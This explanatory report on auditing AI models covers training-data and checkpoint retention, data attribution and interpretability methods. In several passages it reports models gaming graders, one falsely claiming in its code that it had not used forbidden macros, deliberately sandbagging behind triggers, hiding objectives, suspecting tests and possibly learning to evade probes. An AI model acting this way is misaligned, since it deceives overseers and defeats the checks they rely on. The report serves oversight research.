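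Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Anyone with the training data could have read about this behaviour there, but none of the tools gave the investigator that data, and the investigator rarely noticed the behaviour in ordinary chat. One tool came close to reconstructing the data by making the models write the user's side of a conversation. They produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, much like the users in the data. With this clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained less heavily against confessing.

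In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors had to find which of five models were deliberately underperforming. Two of them underperformed unless the prompt contained a particular trigger. The auditors classified one model correctly using prompts and probes, and two when they could also fine-tune the models. They would have classified three correctly by calling all five honest. Training data might have helped more than either kind of access, because examples that teach a model to respond to a trigger usually contain the trigger. The AI Security Institute adds that further training on the task can remove sandbagging, but outside testers don't always have the access this requires.

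Goyal and colleagues varied how much of a model's internal activity an auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a detector the auditor could train. More queries helped most in measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently, while internal access helped most in detecting lies by language models. The researchers scored each lie detector by how often it ranked a random lie above a random honest reply, where guessing scores 0.5. A detector with 3,000 transcripts but no internal access scored 0.90, and one with 100 transcripts and one layer of activations scored 0.92. On kinds of lies absent from their training data, even detectors with full access averaged only 0.67.

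None of these studies gave some auditors the training data and withheld it from others while keeping everything else equal, so we don't know how much access to the data improves an audit's chance of finding a hidden behaviour. The case for keeping the data depends more on what an auditor needs after finding such a behaviour.

### Dating a behaviour with checkpoints

OLMo-3's developers published checkpoints from the end of each of four training stages: pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL on tasks with checkable answers. Dhoot chose 100 questions that the pretrained model could answer at least half the time, added a wrong answer to the information given with each one, and ran every checkpoint 20 times on each question.

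The pretrained model gave the answer planted in the hint in about one run in ten. Fine-tuning on examples nearly doubled that rate, but the model concealed the hint's influence in only 43% of those runs. After training on pairs of answers, concealment rose above 50%, and the model changed constants or dropped minus signs until its working led to the planted answer. The model followed the hint least often after RL, but its rate of concealment stayed about the same.

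The real increase in concealment came in the middle of training, so an auditor with only the first and last checkpoints would have missed it. Hint-following and concealment were both lower at the end than at the start, which would have looked like steady improvement, but the pretrained model's high concealment score was mostly an artefact of rambling or missing reasoning.

Hint-following rose and then fell in these results, so a binary search of the checkpoints could miss its peak. If a behaviour appears once and then stays, a binary search can locate its start among 100 checkpoints in about seven tests, because each test halves the range.

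Dhoot studied one family of models and relied on an AI judge to score the reasoning. Four checkpoints also can show only the stage of training in which a change occurred. To find which data caused the change, an investigator needs the data from that stage and, ideally, checkpoints saved during it.

### Tracing a behaviour to its data

When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that such errors come from accidental patterns in training data, for instance if questions phrased a certain way usually came with a correction. They could not observe which features of a prompt triggered the errors in closed models like Haiku.

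Murray and colleagues could go further with Tülu 3, because its developers had released all of its training data. Their tool starts from a bad answer, identifies the feature of the prompt that probably triggered it, and finds training data where that feature appeared alongside the unwanted behaviour. The causes were often simple, such as an unnoticed correlation. They also changed the data in experiments to check that it was the cause.

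Other methods estimate how much each training example affected a particular output. In the simplest form of training, a step on example *z* changes the weights by −η∇L(*z*). Here L is the loss, which is lower when the model finds a text more likely, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and η is the step size. The effect on the loss for some other output *q* is therefore:

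change in L(*q*) ≈ −η ∇L(*q*) · ∇L(*z*)

Suppose a model has only two weights, the gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and η is 0.1. The loss on *q* changes by −0.1 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) = −0.3, so training on *z* made *q* more likely.

The gradients change as the weights do, so an investigator has to repeat the calculation at several checkpoints and add the results. This requires the example, the step size, a record of when the example was used in training, and a checkpoint from around that time. With only the final weights, the investigator can estimate how the example would affect the finished model, but not how it affected the model during training.

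Reading the data is a poor substitute for these methods. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built thousands of small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. A model trained on one of them, a set of everyday questions and answers, apologised repeatedly when criticised. Machine-learning researchers who read such datasets predicted a side effect correctly 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A frontier model scored 86%, partly by often choosing one very common side effect. When the only correct answer was the effect that the dataset was built to cause, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing.

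Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset meant to teach it business skills. Ye and colleagues report that the dataset made the model more dishonest, which was discovered only after release. A developer who suspects that a dataset caused such a problem can check by retraining without it, starting from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on it. One retraining run may not be enough, since some of the side effects that Ye and colleagues studied did not reappear when they trained on the same data again.

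### Whether the test was in the training data

AISI could not rule out that the maths problems GPT-6 Astra solved without written working were in its training data. If OpenAI kept that data, it can search for the problems, although a simple search would miss reworded versions.

Even developers can be wrong about what they trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally reported that the model had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Anthropic then corrected the card to say that the training data had also included the public test set, and replaced a chart of the model's scores on that test set with scores from a semi-private set that the model had not trained on.

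Outsiders who can't see the training data can still look for signs that a model was trained on a particular document. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) does this using the probabilities the model assigns to each token. To test for fine-tuning data, it also compares the model with the version from before fine-tuning, so outsiders need to be able to query that version too. RL data is harder to detect from outside. Many such tests rely on memorisation, and *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) points out that they are ill-suited to RL, where documents may affect the model only indirectly, through the rewards.

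### Transcripts and the rewards behind them

RL transcripts can reveal a behaviour before a model is released. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts, had another model summarise them, and asked researchers to review the results. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Anthropic thought this was more common than in earlier models but called the comparison anecdotal. It could be more confident if it had reviewed the earlier models' transcripts in the same way.

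The number of transcripts to keep depends on how rare the behaviour is. If a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of transcripts, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no examples (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 transcripts, a developer would need to keep about 300,000.

A transcript alone doesn't show whether training encouraged what the model did. To find out, an auditor also needs the score, the grader's code and the text the grader received. OpenAI could look for grading errors in past runs because it still had records of them.

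### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a complete copy of the training text may not reveal where a behaviour came from. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told one model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on those numbers. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, the second model sometimes picked up the obsession, giving answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", although the fine-tuning data never mentioned cats.

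More worrying behaviours can spread in the same way. In one experiment in *Beyond Owls* (2026), models trained only on another model's number sequences attempted hacks in 58.3% of game episodes.

The effect seems to require that both models start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences would transfer between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated families, and found no transfer in either direction. The same list of numbers could therefore change one model and leave another unaffected. OpenAI has also linked model-generated data to chain-of-thought controllability. A developer who keeps such data should record which model and version wrote it, and with what instructions.

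The same applies to models that give scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write invented syllables or numbers, and had a judge model with a favourite animal score the output. The small models never saw anything the judge wrote, but in 17 of 48 combinations of models, animals and other conditions, the judge's preference passed to them through the scores alone. The shifts were small, and Kim and Choi did not detect transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

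It is unclear how much this matters for frontier training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, the effect may matter less when developers train all of a model's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes identifying acquired traits from the change in a model's weights, without the data that caused them, so investigators may not need the text to find such a trait. For a model trained in the ordinary way, measuring the change in weights requires checkpoints from before and after.

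### What it costs to keep checkpoints

A common training setup stores 14 bytes for each parameter: its value in 2 bytes, a more precise 4-byte master copy, and two 4-byte values that the optimiser uses to adjust its steps. For a model with a trillion parameters, one checkpoint takes 14 terabytes, and 100 take 1.4 petabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing all 100 would cost $336,000 a year.

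A year of storage would cost 0.2% as much as repeating the training run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens requires 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 83 million hours, which at $2 an hour comes to about $167 million.

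If the model were a mixture of experts that used only a tenth of its parameters for each token, the run would cost about $17 million, and a year of storage would cost about 2% of that. These prices are illustrative, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of 50 for a year of storage to cost as much as retraining. A second run also might not produce the same behaviour.

Developers can also store less, because testing a checkpoint's behaviour requires only the 2-byte weights. The other values matter mainly for resuming training. Keeping everything for every tenth checkpoint and only the weights for the rest would reduce the total from 1,400 terabytes to 320. At 4 bytes per token, the 20 trillion tokens of training text take up 80 terabytes, less than six full checkpoints.

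### Privacy, copyright and security

Privacy is a better reason than cost for not keeping everything. Training data can include private conversations that people may have a right to have deleted. Rules on AI procurement already contain this tension between keeping data and deleting it. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) examined a Canadian directive that requires agencies to make data traceable and also to retain and dispose of it lawfully. They concluded that technical methods alone can't settle what to retain or what trusted auditors may see.

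One compromise is to delete the text but keep its source, its date and a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the text. Someone who has a copy of a document can then check whether it was in the data. But changing a single character in the text completely changes an ordinary fingerprint, and nobody can calculate a document's effect on the model from its fingerprint.

Copyright raises a similar problem. A full archive contains every copyrighted work that the model trained on, and the owners might use it as evidence in court. A developer may therefore want to delete data that an auditor would want to see. Keeping only links to the sources would reduce the legal risk, but web pages change and disappear.

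Security is the most serious objection to keeping checkpoints, because each one is another copy of the model that someone could steal. A checkpoint saved before the model learned to refuse harmful requests can be more dangerous than the released model. RL transcripts from cybersecurity tasks may contain working attacks. Developers can encrypt these records and keep them offline, and they don't have to give outsiders copies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to training data and similar material as highly limited today.

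A developer could also reduce the risk by keeping fewer checkpoints. With 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, an auditor could date a lasting change only to within 5% of the run, compared with 1% for 100 checkpoints, and would be more likely to miss a temporary behaviour.

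## What can be read from a model that was not built to be read

An auditor who has a model's saved weights can run the model again and study the numbers it computes. Simpler methods only vary the model's inputs and compare its answers. Both kinds of method give post-hoc explanations, because they are applied to a finished model. Neither requires planning before training, so they are the main alternative to fixing inspectability requirements in advance.

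There is a strong case for relying on methods that read a model after it is built. They work on the models people use. For example, Anthropic researchers trained a tool that translates the activations of Google's Gemma 3 into English without changing Gemma. These methods also don't reduce a model's capability, because they leave its weights alone. And a model that nobody can read today may become readable later, since its weights stay the same while the methods improve. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the J-lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. By October, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described a version that more reliably picked up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning and could replace the old lens on the same model.

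People who write a requirement before training can't account for methods that nobody has invented yet. They might even rule out a design that would be easy to read with later methods.

### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

Models use far more concepts than a layer has numbers, so they store concepts as directions, and there isn't room for all the directions to be at right angles. This is called superposition, and it makes a network harder to read than if each number in a layer stood for one concept.

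Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the model needs three concepts. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

We measure how strongly a concept is present by taking the dot product of the activations with the concept's direction, which means multiplying them number by number and adding the results. The dot product of each direction is 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the other two.

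If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a rule that treats negative readings as zero gives the right answer. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts look half as strong as they are. If all three are present, they cancel out, and the activations are the same as if none were present.

The model can tolerate these errors because they are rare. If each concept is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide only about 3 times in 10,000. But neither number in the layer has a simple meaning. The first, for example, rises with A and falls with B or C. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes an early attempt to read individual neurons, in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. Only 5,203 of these explanations,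 under 2%, captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

Superposition also makes the connections between concepts misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Each token has a direct connection to each possible next token, which makes 16.8 million connections. All of them pass through the same 256 numbers, and only 2.1 million weights determine their strengths, so training can't set each connection separately. Strengthening a useful one changes others. Connections that do nothing useful, or do harm, are called interference weights.

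The strongest direct connection from the token "IN", for example, is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Someone reading the weights might wrongly conclude that the model had learned a rule about this pair. When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, other paths outweigh this connection and the model correctly predicts "E".

Turner and colleagues looked for a way to filter out the interference. The model has about 331 million connections of all kinds. They ranked these by how much each one affects the output and removed the weakest 70%, which raised the model's loss by only 0.01, from roughly 3.3. But nearly half of the connections in a random sample helped the model's predictions at least slightly. Preserving 90% of the total benefit would require keeping an estimated 2.4% of all connections, or about 8 million, almost three times the number of weights in the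 model. A model with a trillion parameters is more than 300,000 times larger than this one. The researchers suspect that the model would look simpler if described in better units than tokens and features, but they haven't found such units.

### The argument over neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, argued that researchers had misread their early evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

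In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames most of the confusion in InceptionV1's last layer on flaws in the model's architecture. Almost none of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary architectural improvements, with no change to the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret.

This result supports both sides of the argument about early requirements. If standard modern networks are already readable, developers have less reason to adopt special designs. But only the architecture changed in this comparison, so it also shows that an early choice can determine how much people can read later. The engineers who made these improvements wanted deep layers to learn better and made the networks more readable by accident.

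There is some evidence that individual neurons in language models can be interpreted. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but adds the name "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, cites their finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a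 mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, there would still be interference. The connection from "IN" to "utions" doesn't pass through any neurons, so it would be just as misleading.

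### Explaining an answer by its inputs

The main post-hoc methods need different evidence and fail in different ways.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (LIME, SHAP) | One input, and the model's answers to altered versions | A score for each part of the input | Developers can build models that fool it | Common, but mostly on simpler models |
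| Linear probe | Labelled activations | A score for one property | Finds only what someone thought to label | Monitoring in some products |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many unlabelled activations | A dictionary of features | Can miss rare concepts | Research and audits, with disputed value |
| Circuit tracing | One prompt and a dictionary of features | A graph of the features behind one answer | Covers one prompt at a time | Checking other methods |
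| Natural language autoencoder | One activation vector | A few short paragraphs | Makes false claims | Audits before release |

LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) use only a model's inputs and outputs. LIME makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple formula to the model's answers. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It adds the features of the input in every possible order and averages what each one contributes.

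Suppose a lending model gives an applicant a 20% chance of approval when it is given neither income nor postcode, 50% with only the income, 30% with only the postcode and 90% with both. Income adds 30 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 45. The postcode adds 10 or 40, so its score is 25. The scores add up to the 70-point difference, but they don't show that the postcode adds four times as much when the model already has the income.

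A dishonest developer can also manipulate the scores. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, point out that a model can be built so that SHAP credits harmless features while the model's real decisions depend on sensitive ones. This works because the altered inputs SHAP uses often look artificial, so the model can detect them and rely on the harmless features only for those inputs.

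Some explanations of image models failed a simple test. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether this changed the heat maps that were supposed to show which pixels had mattered. The maps should have changed completely, because a network with random weights has learned nothing. Plain gradient maps did change, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation barely did. They mostly traced the edges in the picture, which are the same whatever the network has learned. People had found these maps convincing, so the plausibility of an explanation is poor evidence that it accurately describes the model.

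### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the activation vector, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples. A probe takes one multiplication per activation, so a developer can run it on every token a model processes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to earn a reward, and reports that a clear internal signal accompanies the cheating. Goodfire sells such tools, so independent tests would be welcome. They should include kinds of cheating absent from the probes' training data, because the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues built did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

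Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labels. They learn a large dictionary of directions and describe each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

The *d*s are the directions in the dictionary, and the *f*s show how strongly each one is present. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many directions at once, so most of the *f*s are zero. Ideally, an SAE trained on the two-number layer would recover A, B and C. The directions have no names, so a person or another model has to work out what each one means from the texts that activate it.

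SAEs did poorly in tests in 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues compared ordinary probes with probes built on SAE features in over a hundred classification tasks. They included conditions that should have favoured SAEs, such as scarce data and wrong labels, but the SAEs gave no consistent advantage. In AxBench, a Stanford benchmark, simple methods also beat SAEs at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations.

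*Steering LLMs?* (2026) has since challenged the steering result, reporting that SAEs can outperform simple baselines on the same benchmark. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines whether the field's tests of SAEs can be trusted. Anthropic was still developing new kinds of SAE in June, according to that month's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption behind SAEs that a very large catalogue of features would fully describe a model's computation. Sengupta and colleagues add that SAEs don't reliably learn the same features from one training run to the next. An auditor can still use a feature as a clue, but the absence of a feature for deception wouldn't be good evidence that a model is honest.

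Circuit tracing connects the features by estimating how much each one contributed to others and to the answer. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one case, researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. A circuit trace showed that it had computed the answer while reading the question, and that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". Researchers trace one prompt at a time partly because interference makes a general map of the connections hard to read.

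### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model they want to read. One copy receives an activation vector and describes it in words. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. RL rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild the vector accurately:

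variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors) / (average squared distance of the originals from their mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average vector scores 0. The copies are first trained on summaries of ordinary text, which brings their scores to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

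This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments that skipped the practice stage, some runs did produce garbled text while their scores rose. With the finished versions, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

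False claims are a bigger problem. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could measure reliability only for claims about the text, because there is no comparable way to check a claim about what the model was thinking.

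The researchers checked whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the tool indicated that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model switched its rhyme to "mouse" or "house".

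The hidden-objective model from the auditing game was a harder test. AI investigators with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause of its behaviour without seeing any of its training data, while SAEs trained on general text did not reliably help. But the researchers chose to read a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work had found relevant features there, and an auditor of a new model wouldn't have that guidance. Autoencoders that read a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed some of the model's individual biases but not the objective behind them.

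The method also takes a lot of compute to run, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation vector. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Training is more affordable for a mid-sized model. For Gemma 3 27B, the RL stage took a day and a half on 16 chips, or 576 chip-hours, which would cost around $1,150 at $2 per chip-hour.

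### Problems that internal methods found

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The natural language autoencoder showed that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched. In one conversation the user mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed this to champagne. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The autoencoder's output led them to this idea, but they could confirm it only because Anthropic had kept the data.

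In another case, a training task instructed Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader, but none of this appeared in its written reasoning.

The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They read 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. The tool flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The tool flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. As expected, the rate also rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal sense of being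 tested and fell when they weakened it.

This is good evidence that internal methods can reveal things the written reasoning leaves out, but much weaker evidence that they would reveal everything. On a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the autoencoder found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, apparently because 50 tokens were too small a sample of a long response. If only 1% of tokens carried a sign of suspicion, a random sample of 50 would miss them all about 60% of the time.

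Long agent runs are even harder to interpret. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as saying that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". The team was referring to agents with long chains of thought in complex environments. The Hugging Face attack was this kind of behaviour.

### Early choices that help or hinder

Post-hoc methods need some preparation, though less than other kinds of inspection. An investigator has to be able to run the model and extract its activations, which was impossible for the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Storing all the activations of a model with 100 layers of 10,000 two-byte numbers would take 2 megabytes per token, or 20 gigabytes for a 10,000-token transcript. It is more efficient to keep the weights and the exact transcript and recompute the activations when someone needs them.

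The developer should also keep the software and settings used to run the model. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 gave an even number when asked for an odd one, because its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Small numerical differences in how the model ran could change the result, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

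Developers can also train a companion model, such as a natural language autoencoder, that makes the main one easier to read. These autoencoders seem to transfer between versions of a model, and Anthropic usually builds them from copies saved early in post-training. A developer who does the same can have the tool ready when training ends, while one who starts only then has to delay the release or release the model without it.

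*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by Transluce, a research organisation, to train a model on a large number of experiments on one subject model. People could then ask the trained model questions, such as whether the subject model has an objective it wouldn't disclose. This would require extensive access to the subject model. Weight-sparse transformers are instead built to be readable, with most of their connections set to zero.

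Architecture matters even for methods meant to work on any model. The published tests cover open models and a few of Anthropic's, and testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the labs knows whether the neuron results hold for unpublished architectures. In a looped model, a layer may hold different information on each pass, so a tool trained on the first pass might misread the fourth.

RL could also spoil these methods. If a developer penalised a model whenever a probe detected cheating, the model might learn to cheat in a way the probe can't detect, just as it can learn to leave cheating out of its written reasoning. The developer should therefore decide before RL starts which internal methods to keep out of the reward, so that an auditor has at least one that training hasn't influenced.

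### What the leading teams now expect

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence on the decision was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew it was being tested.

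Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its priorities include monitoring for misaligned thoughts that models don't write down and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Lindsey says this work is needed more now because written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

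Developers who start training a model now will probably release it within that period. They can reasonably expect better probes and better translations of activations by then, and should plan for the access and companion models these require. They shouldn't count on a method that can show a finished model has no hidden objective, because neither team expects to have one that soon.

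## Models built to be read, and what they cost

A developer can constrain a model in advance so that people can read its computation, instead of waiting for better post-hoc methods. The main advantage of such a model, which researchers call inherently interpretable, is that its explanations are faithful, meaning they match the computation it performs. The drawbacks depend heavily on the task. For some decisions based on tabular data, a readable model loses no accuracy, but the most thoroughly readable language models so far need at least a hundred times as much computing power as ordinary ones.

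### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models wherever they can. An explanation, in her sense, is a second model that imitates the black box. If it did so perfectly, the black box would be unnecessary. Explanations therefore "must be wrong" somewhere, and one that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%.

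Even a close imitation can mislead, because it may reach the same answers from different facts. US courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to predict whether people will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation that used race could predict the scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS calculated them.

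Her other main claim is that interpretable models are often just as accurate. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, it did about as well as this list of rules, which an algorithm called CORELS found:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
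3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A defendant can check this list by hand. COMPAS is harder to check and gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they enter each of 130 factors with a 1% error rate, 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

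With λ = 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Such searches can be very slow in the worst case, but this one took less than a minute.

Rudin argues that simple, accurate models probably exist in many fields. A finite dataset usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that people can read at least one of them. She also found that readability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led her team to errors in the data.

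She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

### Why language models are a different case

One reply to Rudin is that useful explanations don't have to be perfectly faithful. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that science is full of idealisations, deliberate distortions that aid understanding. Astronomers, for instance, often treat a planet as a single point, but they also know when its size starts to matter. Readers of a post-hoc explanation often don't know where it departs from the model, and it might do so in exactly the cases an audit is meant to find.

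Another reply is that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input, and a predictor built from the black box's SHAP explanations. Given one positive and one negative case, the black box ranked them correctly 91.7% of the time, the interpretable model 90.0% and the SHAP predictor 89.5%. The explanations therefore conveyed nearly as much about the task as the interpretable model did. But a predictor built from unfaithful explanations could also score well, as the paper acknowledges, and ProPublica's model of COMPAS has the same problem.

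The most important reply for AI safety is that Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features. People understand a feature such as "number of prior offences" before it is put into a model. A language model starts from tokens, whose meaning depends on the surrounding text, and has to form its own concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) notes that classic transparent models, such as linear regression, were not expressive enough for complex language tasks. Nobody has found a readable model as capable as a frontier language model, though one may exist.

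Rudin's claim about explanations also applies less to some methods for studying language models. When researchers check a circuit trace by changing the model's activations, they test it against the model's internal computation as well as its answers. The trace can still be incomplete or wrong, but not for the reason Rudin gives.

Gao, Meng and colleagues distinguish the two approaches by whether the computation runs through the readable parts, so that changing them changes the output. By this test, a chain of thought counts as partly built in when a problem is too long for a single pass, because the model has to read its own text to continue. A limit on opaque serial depth is therefore a mild form of design for interpretability, and frontier developers already know how to meet it.

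### How the type of model affects the difficulty of explaining it

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, found a way to prove that some types of model are harder to explain than others. They considered models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, and asked how quickly the work of answering a question about a decision grows with the size of the model. One question was how few inputs would have to change to reverse the decision.

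This is easy for a decision tree. Suppose a lender's tree first asks whether an applicant's income is high. If it is, the tree approves applicants without debts. If it isn't, the tree approves applicants with a guarantor. It therefore rejects someone with a low income, debts and no guarantor. To find the smallest change that would reverse this, we work from the bottom of the tree to the top:

- At the question about a guarantor, one change leads to approval.
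- At the question about debts, one change leads to approval.
- At the question about income, keeping the low income leaves a cost of 1, while changing it makes the total 1 + 1 = 2.

The smallest change is 1, which is to find a guarantor. This method visits each question once, so it remains fast for large trees.

For neural networks, the same problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Checking every possibility soon becomes impractical, since there are about 19 trillion ways to change ten or fewer of 100 inputs.

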